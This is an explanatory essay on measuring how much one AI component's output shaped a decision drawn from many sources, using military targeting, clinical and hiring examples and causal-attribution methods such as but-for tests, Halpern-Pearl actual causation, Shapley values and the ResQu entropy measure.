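# Tracing how much one AI component's output shaped a decision drawn from many sources

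## How several sources become one decision, and what can be traced

Many important decisions now draw on both human and machine information. An intensive-care doctor reads monitors, laboratory results and a model's risk prediction before choosing a treatment. A targeting officer looks at satellite images, intercepted calls, analysts' reports and the outputs of several AI models, often on one screen. In both cases a person formally decides, and the software that informs or recommends is called a decision-support system. If the decision turns out badly, investigators, courts and the people it harmed will ask how much one particular AI output contributed to it. The question became urgent in 2026 after the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) calls the strike a major case study in the risks of AI.

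Here, a source is anything that supplies information to a decision, such as a sensor, an analyst, a database or an AI model. A component is one AI model or tool among those sources. Its influence is the difference its output made to the decision compared with a stated alternative, called the baseline. Influence therefore depends on the baseline, because an output can make a large difference compared with no output but none compared with what a competent analyst would have written instead.

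### Fusion

Combining several sources into one estimate, list or picture is called fusion, an idea that comes from military sensor work. The most widely used model of fusion dates from 1987 and is named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence body. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) reproduces the JDL's original definition, which covered associating, correlating and combining data to work out where things are, what they are and how much of a threat they pose. A later version cut this down to combining data "to estimate or predict entity states". *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) cites a mathematical definition, in which fusion means computing a posterior probability, which is the probability of a claim given all the observations.

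The JDL model divides data fusion into levels. From lowest to highest, they cover raw signals, individual objects, situations (how the objects relate to one another), threats, and management of the fusion process itself. According to *DF-DM* (2024), a paper on fusion methods, researchers later added levels for the user and for mission management because the earlier model left human participation unclear.

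Each level uses the output of the level below and drops some of the detail. A threat assessment may contain the words "military vehicle" but omit the image, the name of the model that labelled it and the model's confidence. Someone can recover these details only if the system kept the label's provenance, the record of where the label came from and what was done to it.

Current platforms put many components into this path. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir that takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. Computer-vision models detect and track objects in the images, and language-processing models search the text for people, places and intentions. Users can ask the system questions in plain English and set rules that trigger notifications.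 Wood and colleagues note that much of this description rests on Palantir's own marketing. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for the US military, has a similar design. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a "single pane of glass" over many data sources and tools. Some of those tools identify objects, while others compare courses of action or estimate collateral damage.

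A symbol on a commander's map may come from two or three models and an analyst. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, stress that people and systems interact in several layers, not just as one person consulting one machine. They also warn of a "cascading effect". For example, a logistics tool that decides which weapons go where has no part in choosing targets, but it affects what force a commander can later use. They concede that outsiders without privileged access can rarely identify an AI system's precise role in a particular use of force.

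Access alone would not always show how much the AI shaped a decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how intensive-care doctors use AI when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They treat the interface as a collection of separate cues, whereas most research assumes that the AI makes one recommendation and the doctor accepts or rejects it. In one of their prototypes, the doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the patient's predicted risk under that plan, along with how often doctors chose it for similar patients. The figures change if the doctor selects another plan, so the doctor's own thinking partly determines what the AI displays. The researchers note that interactive designs like this make the AI's specific influence harder to pinpoint.

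### How a component can shape a decision

An AI component shapes a decision most visibly when it proposes an option. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly through journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, scores people on features such as their phone patterns and social connections, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A proposal like that leaves an entry that investigators can point to, with a score and presumably a date. But the entry shows only part of the effect, because a reviewer who receives a nominated building checks that building and may never look at the one next door.

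Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, observe that a tool for prioritising targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. The ranked list may be kept on file, but there is usually no record of how far down it anyone read.

A study of hiring shows how much depends on where the tool sits. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed an AI recruitment tool before a municipality brought it into use. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. The researchers modelled three placements:

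- As an intake filter, it removes only candidates who lack a mandatory qualification. Recruiters and the hiring manager score everyone else themselves.
- As a ranker, it replaces those human scores. A selection meeting still considers all the candidates, but nobody arrives with an independent opinion, and overriding the ranking means reading through each candidate's detailed scores.
- As a cut-off, it replaces the meeting too. Only the top group goes on to tests and interviews, and no human assessor ever sees the rest.

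The software is identical in all three. Its accuracy, however well measured, therefore says little about its influence.

The cut-off is a case of filtering, which shapes a decision by removing items. The final list doesn't show what was removed, so an investigator needs the list from before the filter. The investigator also needs a baseline for measuring the filter's effect. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) considers an AI "rule-out" for breast-cancer screening that would remove low-risk mammograms before a radiologist reads them. The filter would have removed 223 cases of cancer. Radiologists working without it had called back 141 of those patients for further examination and missed the other 82. The filter therefore loses 223 cancers compared with perfect detection, but 141 compared with what radiologists actually did. It also kept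 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed. If they caught 70% of these when reading the remaining cases, the net loss would fall from 141 to 95.

A summary can be examined later, but it does not show what it left out or how it influenced its reader. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people AI summaries of Amazon customer reviews, along with some of the reviews. They had edited each summary by hand into a favourable and an unfavourable version that covered the same features. On a five-point scale, opinions of the product moved about 0.64 points towards the summary on average, and they moved further when the summary came before the reviews. Participants preferred the reviews and often underestimated how far the summary had swayed them. Shopping for dog leashes is very different from intelligence analysis, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still,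 the finding is a reason to be cautious about asking decision-makers afterwards which source convinced them.

A component can also shape a decision by failing to raise a warning. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four language models on 64 constructed radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a second, far more dangerous finding. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The gap varies between models. It ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models in the wider study, and the 8% figure came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Where the gap exists, the log will contain a competent answer to the user's question and nothing that looks like an error.

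Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians are reassured when a trusted system raises no alert, and so look less hard. If they then miss the diagnosis, the incident record shows a human omission "with no AI fingerprint". The paper is conceptual and does not measure this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes older supporting evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks, in which people overlooked problems that conventional automated systems had failed to flag.

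Speed is the hardest influence to see because it doesn't correspond to any single output. RUSI's analysis cites claims that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and raises the concern that militaries are trading deliberation for pace. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI among military cadets and the public, warns that pressure to decide quickly could lead officers to hand authority to decision-support systems even when they know the systems introduce errors. Every output in a file could be correct even if the process left nobody time to check an outdated database entry. An investigator would instead have to compare workloads and timestamps with those of a slower process.

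### Presence, difference and responsibility

"AI was used in the decision" can mean at least three things: a component's output was among the sources, the output affected the decision, or someone must answer for the decision because of the output. Public argument tends to confuse these meanings.

Presence is established from records such as logs, timestamps, file versions and provenance data. It comes in degrees, since a system may produce an output that never reaches the screen, and people may not read one that does. Records can fail to show even presence. The recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues examined sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead of scoring them automatically, and the results did not show the recruiter which scores came from people.

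Showing that an output made a difference requires comparing the actual decision with the one that would have been made under the baseline. Logs don't contain that second decision, so the useful evidence comes from experiments in which some people see the AI's output and others do not, and from ablation, which means removing or replacing one input and running the system again. Theories of causation help define the right comparison.

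Partial records are weaker evidence here than they look. Brännström and colleagues give a formal example in which six documented steps and one undocumented path all lead from the same starting point to the same outcome. Because the undocumented path might have overridden everything else, the record supports only the conclusion that the starting point led to the outcome, and gives no grounds for crediting any of the six documented steps. In a targeting file, the undocumented path could be a private conversation between two officers.

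Responsibility depends on law, orders, contracts and professional duties. A party's causal contribution to an outcome, called causal responsibility, is relevant but doesn't settle who is responsible. A RUSI publication argues that commanders and analysts must remain accountable for errors that harm civilians, even if no human explicitly decided to strike the target. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system redirects the attention and confidence that went into it. A finding that an output made no difference also doesn't excuse a person whose job was to check it.

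The hiring study shows that the three can differ in practice. It lists questions that people in different roles are entitled to ask, and uses a model of the hiring process to judge which ones can be answered. When the tool ranked candidates, an appeals assessor could only partly establish what a decision was based on. The design of the process showed whether the decision would have differed under other facts, but its logs did not. A hiring manager asking "Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached?" could get a full answer when the tool was used at intake, but no answer for the candidates below a cut-off. Under the old process, though, recruiters kept such informal notes that an HR manager could not reconstruct from them how a decision had been reached. The ranker's scores would have made that partly possible.

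### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what "difference" can mean. A commander must decide whether a building is military, and will act if the probability is 80% or more. Before any specific evidence arrives, the probability is 10%.

The calculation is easier with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the 80% threshold gives odds of 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

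Suppose an image classifier flags 60% of military buildings and 10% of civilian ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 6. Among 1,000 buildings, 100 of them military, it would flag 60 military buildings and 90 civilian ones. A flagged building would therefore have a 40% chance of being military, not the six-in-seven chance that a likelihood ratio of 6 might suggest.

An analyst's report (likelihood ratio 4) and an intercepted message (3) also point to military use. Together the three sources multiply the odds by 6 × 4 × 3 = 72, from 1/9 to 8. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which gives 8/9, or 88.9%, and the commander acts. Adding a language model's assessment of separate reporting, with a likelihood ratio of 5, raises the odds to 40 and the probability to 40/41, or 97.6%.

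| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the building is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1/9 | 10% |
| Image classifier | 6 | 2/3 | 40% |
| Analyst's report | 4 | 8/3 | 72.7% |
| Intercept | 3 | 8 | 88.9% |
| Language model's assessment | 5 | 40 | 97.6% |

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the building was military, one source's output would not help us predict another's. The language model must therefore work from separate reporting. If it had only summarised the analyst's report, multiplying by 5 would have counted the same information twice. Real staffs rarely write down likelihood ratios, and they do much of the combining in conversation or in one person's head.

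The rows can go in any order because the product is the same. In the order shown, the language model's output multiplied the odds by five but did not change the action, because the estimate had already passed 80% without it.

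## What theories of causation say about one source's share

In the worked example, the classifier's flag had a likelihood ratio of 6. Turning that ratio into a share of the decision requires a theory of causation, and the existing theories lead to different answers from the same numbers.

The calculations below assume that the commander follows the 80% rule exactly. The odds must rise from 1/9 to 4 before the commander acts, so the likelihood ratios must multiply to at least 36. Removing a source means leaving its ratio out of the product, as if nobody had supplied its output. A later part of this section compares other baselines.

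### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an output caused a decision if the decision would have been different without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern traces the idea back at least to the philosopher David Hume in 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

With three sources, the flag passes. Without it, the analyst's report and the intercept multiply the odds by only 4 × 3 = 12, so the probability is 57.1% and the commander does not act. The other two sources also pass, since the probability would be only 66.7% without the analyst's report and 72.7% without the intercept.

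Adding the language model's assessment changes the result of the but-for test. The four ratios multiply to 360. Without the flag, the other three multiply to 60, which gives an estimate of 87.0%. Removing any other single source leaves a higher estimate, so no single output passes the test, although without any of them the estimate would have stayed at 10%. This is overdetermination, the standard objection to the but-for test. In Halpern's example, a forest burns after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have been enough.

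The two AI components do pass the test if we remove them together. Only the analyst's report and the intercept remain, and the estimate falls back to 57.1%. The components therefore made a difference together, though neither did alone, so an inquiry that tests them one at a time could miss their joint effect.

Whether a source is a but-for cause also depends on the threshold. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, killing the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is, and if it takes 50, neither is. Similarly, under the commander's rule with three sources, all of them are but-for causes at a threshold of 80%, only the classifier is at 60%, and none is at 50%. An investigator who doesn't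 know how sure the commander needed to be cannot apply the but-for test, even with a perfect record of the evidence.

### Actual causation

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. In the running example, each source has a variable that is 1 if its output was present and 0 if not, and the equation for the decision's variable is the 80% rule.

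The definition exists in three versions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which extends the idea beyond models of this kind, uses the latest version because it is the simplest to state. Under that version, a fact or a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the facts had been different while some chosen set of other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had.
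3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If we hold nothing fixed, the second condition is the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore an actual cause, including the flag when there are three sources.

With four sources, the flag is not an actual cause by itself, but any two outputs together are. For example, removing the flag and the analyst's report leaves a product of 15 and an estimate of 62.5%. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause". Under the two earlier versions of the definition, which also allow imagined changes to the other sources, the flag is a cause by itself, because it would have been decisive if the analyst's report had been missing. Some lawyers test whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result, and the flag is also a cause under that test.

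Holding variables fixed matters most in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. The definition correctly counts her throw as a cause because it holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

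The same thing can happen with a late report. Suppose the commander acted on an estimate of 88.9% without opening the language model's assessment, and would have opened it only if the estimate had been too low to act on. Without the flag, the commander would have read the assessment, reached 87.0% and acted anyway, so the flag fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that nobody opened the assessment, removing the flag leaves the estimate at 57.1% and the commander does not act, which makes the flag an actual cause of the decision, unlike the unopened assessment.

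Halpern concludes from cases like this that we can argue that one thing rather than another was the cause only if the model includes a variable whose value would differ between the two stories. In a shooting with two gunmen, that variable might be the side the bullet entered from. Here it is whether anyone opened the file before the decision, which an access log could show but the contents of the two outputs could not.

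### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, everyone who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the vote was 11–0 or 6–5. To distinguish the two elections, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is zero, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

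With three sources, the flag is already decisive, so k = 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. With four, the flag becomes decisive only after one other output is removed, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.

These numbers don't add up to 1, so they aren't shares. All three sources score 1 in the first case, for a total of 3, and all four score 1/2 in the second, for a total of 2. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that a lone voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible.

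The measure can also give a strong source and a weak one the same score. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage and another dumping 100 on a porch that can bear only 999. The porch collapses, and since both loads were necessary, the definition gives each person a degree of 1. (The paper prints 1/2, which looks like a mistake.) Likewise, the classifier, with a ratio of 6, scores no higher than the intercept, with a ratio of 3.

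Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the measure is deterministic and looks back at one known set of actions, whereas a system's designer needs an average over future events. They propose a measure based on entropy instead. Looking back suits an investigation of a single decision, but the deterministic measure also requires knowing exactly how that decision depended on its inputs, which remains a serious limitation.

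### Shapley values

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Imagine the sources arriving one at a time, in random order. Credit each source with the change that occurs when it arrives, and average that credit over all possible orders. For source i among n sources, the formula is:

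φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of sources that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of sources in the set, and v(S) is the result using those sources alone. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is how much adding i to S changes the result.

To divide the decision itself, let v(S) be 1 if the commander would act on the sources in S and 0 otherwise. With three sources, the best pair gives a product of 24, short of the required 36, so the flag makes a difference only when it comes last, after the analyst's report and the intercept. The weight for that set is 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3, which is the flag's share.

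With four sources, any three reach 36 and no two do, so the flag is decisive only when exactly two others have arrived before it. Three pairs can do so, each with a weight of 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12, so the flag's share is 3/12, or 1/4.

We can also divide the change in the estimate among the sources, whether or not the estimate crossed the threshold. Each source multiplies the odds, so the logarithms of their multipliers add, and the flag contributes ln 6 = 1.79 regardless of the order in which the sources arrive. The three sources together contribute ln 72 = 4.28, so the flag's share is 1.79/4.28, or about 42%. Adding the fourth source raises the total to ln 360 = 5.89 and reduces the flag's share to about 30%.

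The flag's share depends slightly on the scale. On the probability scale, the flag adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 42 if it comes straight after the analyst's report. Averaged over all the orders, its share of the movement from the three sources is about 44%, compared with 42% on the log-odds scale.

### Why the answers differ

| Method | What it measures | Three sources | Four sources |
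|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Whether removing the flag alone changes the decision | Yes | No |
| Actual causation (latest version) | Whether the flag is, or belongs to, a smallest set of outputs on which the decision depended | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | How close the flag was to being decisive | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of the decision | The flag's share in crossing the 80% threshold | 1/3 | 1/4 |
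| Shapley value of the log-odds | The flag's share in moving the estimate | 42% | 30% |

These results are compatible because each method measures something different. With four sources, an official could correctly say that the commander would have acted without the classifier, and a critic could also correctly say that the classifier supplied 30% of the evidence.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that Chockler and Halpern's measure allows comparisons between cases, while a value based on Shapley's method compares the parties within one case. In its three-player example, two pairs could each have changed the outcome, and one player belongs to both. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for every player, because it depends only on the smallest such group each player belongs to. The Shapley-based value also reflects the shared player's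 second pair.

The but-for answer is usually the most useful starting point for an inquiry into one AI output, because it establishes whether removing the output would have prevented the harm. The log-odds share is better for judging how much the case depended on the output. A percentage alone is easy to misread, though. The flag's share fell from 42% to 30% even though neither the flag nor the commander's use of it changed.

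### Blame, foreseeability and cost

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds two factors that all of these methods leave out, what anyone could have known and what it would have cost to act differently. It first calculates how much more probable an action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have. If the action made the outcome no more probable, the blame is zero. It then multiplies the result by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost should count. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, his inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but the cost of the alternative removes most of the blame.

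Suppose 10% of the strikes approved with the classifier's help are mistakes, and a slower process with human review of every image would reduce this to 4%. The difference is 0.06. If the review takes three hours and N is 12, the blame is 0.06 × (12 − 3)/12 = 0.045. If N is 4, the blame is 0.06 × (4 − 3)/4 = 0.015. The mathematics doesn't determine N, so whoever does the calculation has to defend the choice.

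Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would account for foreseeability by judging a person by the probabilities he should have had. Their example is a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. The commander could be in a similar position if the classifier's documentation listed a 30% rate of flagging civilian buildings in this region, but the commander assumed 10%. The flag's likelihood ratio would then be 60%/30% = 2, and the three sources' ratios would multiply to 24, giving an estimate of 72.7%, so a commander who had read the documentation would not have acted on the same flag.

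Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build on this work. They describe a decision process as a structural causal model, which is a causal model with a probability distribution over the background conditions. They then compare two policies. Under the human-in-the-loop policy, the AI decides when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. Under the reference policy, a person decides every case. The blameworthiness of adopting the AI is:

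γ × max{0, P(error with AI) − P(error with humans only)}

The factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the blame to reflect the savings from using the AI. The paper leaves its exact form open.

That formula applies to a policy. For a single error, they first ask whether the human-only process would have made the same mistake. If not, the error was avoidable, and responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases to a person. If so, the error was inevitable, and responsibility falls on the human if the AI asked for help, or on the AI and the designer if it didn't.

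A test of this on chest X-rays used a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.896 with the stronger network alone to 0.831 with the combined system. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable, and the AI had asked for help in only two of the inevitable cases. Since no human took part, these counts are not evidence about real doctors.

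In the 83 remaining errors, asking for help would have changed nothing, yet the framework still holds the AI and its designers responsible, because it assumes that an AI should always consider whether a person could help. That may be a good rule for designers, but it is a standard of conduct added to the causal analysis, so a figure for responsibility under this framework should not be read as a figure for influence.

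A second test shows why the reference policy must be chosen carefully. GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders, and the agreement score with the official grades was 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reported blameworthiness was 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This figure compares the system with perfect agreement, so it doesn't show how much worse the system was than a second human grader would have been.

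### A warning that never came

An absent output can also be a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, a hospital doctor forgets to treat Billy, who is still ill the next day. The omission is a but-for cause of Billy's illness the next day, but so is the inaction of each of the hospital's 99 other doctors, who didn't treat him either.

To solve this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat just the patients assigned to them, so only Billy's own doctor counts as a cause. What is normal can depend on frequency, morality, convention or formal standards. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of death if it fell below the legal standard, but may not if it met the standard.

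Suppose a fifth tool should have detected signs of civilian use but did not, and its warning would have had a likelihood ratio of 1/20. The warning would have reduced the product from 360 to 18 and the estimate from 97.6% to 66.7%, and the commander would not have acted. The missing warning is therefore a but-for cause of the decision, even though none of the four outputs on file is.

That conclusion holds only if a warning was normally expected. If nobody designed the tool to detect civilian use, its silence is like that of the other 99 doctors. The radiology models that left out a dangerous finding when asked about a lung nodule are a harder case, because it is debatable whether the narrow request excuses the omission. To settle such questions, an investigator needs the tool's specification and instructions as well as its output.

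### One source acting through another

The running example treats the analyst's report as independent of the classifier. Suppose instead that the analyst saw the flag and would have written nothing without it, and that the commander, unaware of this, multiplied the ratios as before.

The flag's direct influence is its effect apart from the report. If we remove the flag but keep the report, the four-source product falls to 60 and the commander still acts. The flag's influence through the analyst doesn't change the decision by itself either, because removing the report but keeping the flag leaves a product of 90. But the flag's total influence is decisive, because without the flag there would have been no report. Only the intercept and the language model's assessment would have remained, with a product of 15 and an estimate of 62.5%, and the commander would not have acted.

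Halpern uses a case with the same structure to argue against an earlier definition of causation based on examining one path at a time. The Shapley value also changes if the report counts only when the flag is present. No set of sources then reaches 36 without the flag, but any set containing the flag and two others does. The flag's share of the decision rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and each other source's share falls to 1/6.

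A list of the outputs the commander saw would suggest four separate sources. To find the total influence, an investigator also has to know what the analyst had on screen before writing.

### Choosing the baseline

So far, the alternative to the flag has been no image evidence, but other alternatives are also reasonable. The classifier could have examined the image and not flagged it. It misses 40% of military buildings and leaves 90% of civilian ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, which is evidence against military use. Or a human specialist could have examined the image and reached a more cautious conclusion, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 4.

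| In place of the flag | Likelihood ratio | Estimate with three sources | Estimate with four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image evidence | 1 | 57.1%: does not act | 87.0%: acts |
| Classifier does not flag the building | 4/9 | 37.2%: does not act | 74.8%: does not act |
| Human specialist's opinion | 4 | 84.2%: acts | 96.4%: acts |

With four sources, the flag made no difference compared with having no classifier, but it did compared with a classifier that had correctly passed over a civilian building. With three sources, it made a difference compared with having no classifier, but not compared with the specialist.

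The right baseline depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Someone investigating whether a false alarm mattered would naturally compare it with the correct output, while someone deciding whether a military should use the classifier at all would compare the classifier with whatever would replace it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar choice when they separate blame from praise. They measure blame against the alternative that makes the action look worst, but praise against a default, such as doing nothing. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival merely because he could have shot Tom and didn't.

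### Does a share exist at all?

Advocates of these methods largely accept that an output's share in a decision depends on the chosen model and baseline. Halpern and Pearl define causes only relative to a particular model, and Halpern admits that a modeller can make any claim of causation come out false by choosing what counts as normal. He also knows of no way to prove that one definition of actual cause is the right one. A sceptic could conclude that an output has no share independent of those choices.

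In the river example with a threshold of 80 kilograms, the earlier versions of the definition count the smaller polluter as a cause only if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. If the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, the smaller one isn't a cause. The verdict on a classifier that reports a score could therefore differ from the verdict on one that reports only a flag, even if the commander saw the same thing in both cases.

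Halpern replies that this moves the argument to the right place. People who disagree about causes often disagree about how the world works, and they have to say where when they specify a model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, add that some subjectivity in judgments about causes does not make causation wholly subjective.

The reply is convincing as far as it goes. Another investigator can't check "The AI was 30% responsible" as it stands, but can check "Without the flag, and with the other three outputs unchanged, the estimate would have been 87%" by recalculating the estimate or running the system again without the flag. Stating the baseline lets others find mistakes and test whether the conclusion holds under different baselines, though it doesn't produce a uniquely correct share.

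The person is the hardest part of the model to check. A real commander might have wanted more certainty for a building than for a vehicle, or might have stopped reading after the first alarming item. When nobody knows what rule the commander followed, the answer has to be conditional, such as "if the commander would have held off below 80%, the flag was necessary with three sources and unnecessary with four."

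## Measuring the human's share with information theory

When nobody knows what rule a person followed, we can compare a long run of their decisions with a system's outputs to see how closely they match. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model uses this match to calculate a number between 0 and 1. They call the number the human's responsibility, but it covers only causal contribution, so "the human's share" is a less misleading name.

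### Entropy and the ResQu measure

The model uses entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a choice X whose options have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A choice that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it goes one way 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it never varies, the entropy is zero. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when you know Y.

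Let X be the human's choice and Y the system's output. When the system advises and the human decides, the human's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the choice that the output leaves unexplained:

H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the human's choice, X, and the system's output, Y. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) mistakenly print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the system's output when the human's choice is known.

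Suppose a system flags half the buildings in an area, and an officer approves strikes on 90% of the flagged buildings and 10% of the rest. The officer approves half of all the buildings, so the uncertainty about each decision, H(X), is 1 bit. Knowing whether the system flagged the building reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the officer's share is 47%, even though the officer departed from the system in only one case in ten. With one departure in a hundred, the share would still be 8%. A reader who takes "47% human" to mean that the human overruled the system about half the time will badly overestimate the officer's independence.

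The human's share is zero, the bottom of the scale, when an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light comes on. The operator authorises every shot, but the light fully determines the choices.

Douer and Meyer also predict what the share should be if the person is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. It falls as the system becomes better than the person at telling targets from non-targets. In their example of an autonomous weapon, it drops below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than double the human's. (Sensitivity here is the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in standard deviations.)

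They also find that the human's share can be the same whether a weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator receives the same information either way. That result doesn't account for how long the operator has to respond. An operator with ten seconds to stop a strike is in a much weaker position than one who can prevent one by leaving a request unanswered.

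### Two laboratory experiments

Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts by having 60 students at Tel Aviv University act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be taller. A small square turned red if an automated classifier labeled the item defective and green if it labeled the item intact. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

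The experimenters controlled how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. For half the students, an ideal observer judging by height would have been right 69% of the time, and for the other half, 87%. Every student worked with two classifiers, one 69% accurate and the other 87% accurate, and judged 100 items with each, the first 50 for practice.

Afterwards, the students answered three questions about how much they had relied on the classifier. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a larger contribution by the student.

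| Student | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Students' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The large gap is in the second row, where less accurate students should have followed the accurate classifier almost every time but kept overruling it. A rational student would have required a much taller rectangle to reject an item when the square was green than when it was red. The students adjusted their cut-off height by only about half the ideal amount. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, against 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to follow the square and ignore the rectangle.

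Douer and Meyer's explanation is that these students overestimated themselves. The questionnaire supports this. Less accurate students rated their own ability at 4.5 out of 7, not far below the average of 5.4 that students gave the accurate classifier. A large human share doesn't prove good oversight, because much of the 46% consisted of students replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

The students' ratings put the four pairings in the same order as the measured shares. This is more encouraging about self-reports than the experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose participants often underestimated how much a summary had swayed them. But the students learned after every item whether they had been right, which people who read product reviews or intelligence rarely do. A further analysis suggests that the ratings depended mainly on how good the students thought the classifier was, and less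 on how much they actually contributed. An officer who wrongly thinks a system is poor might sincerely claim too large a share of the decision.

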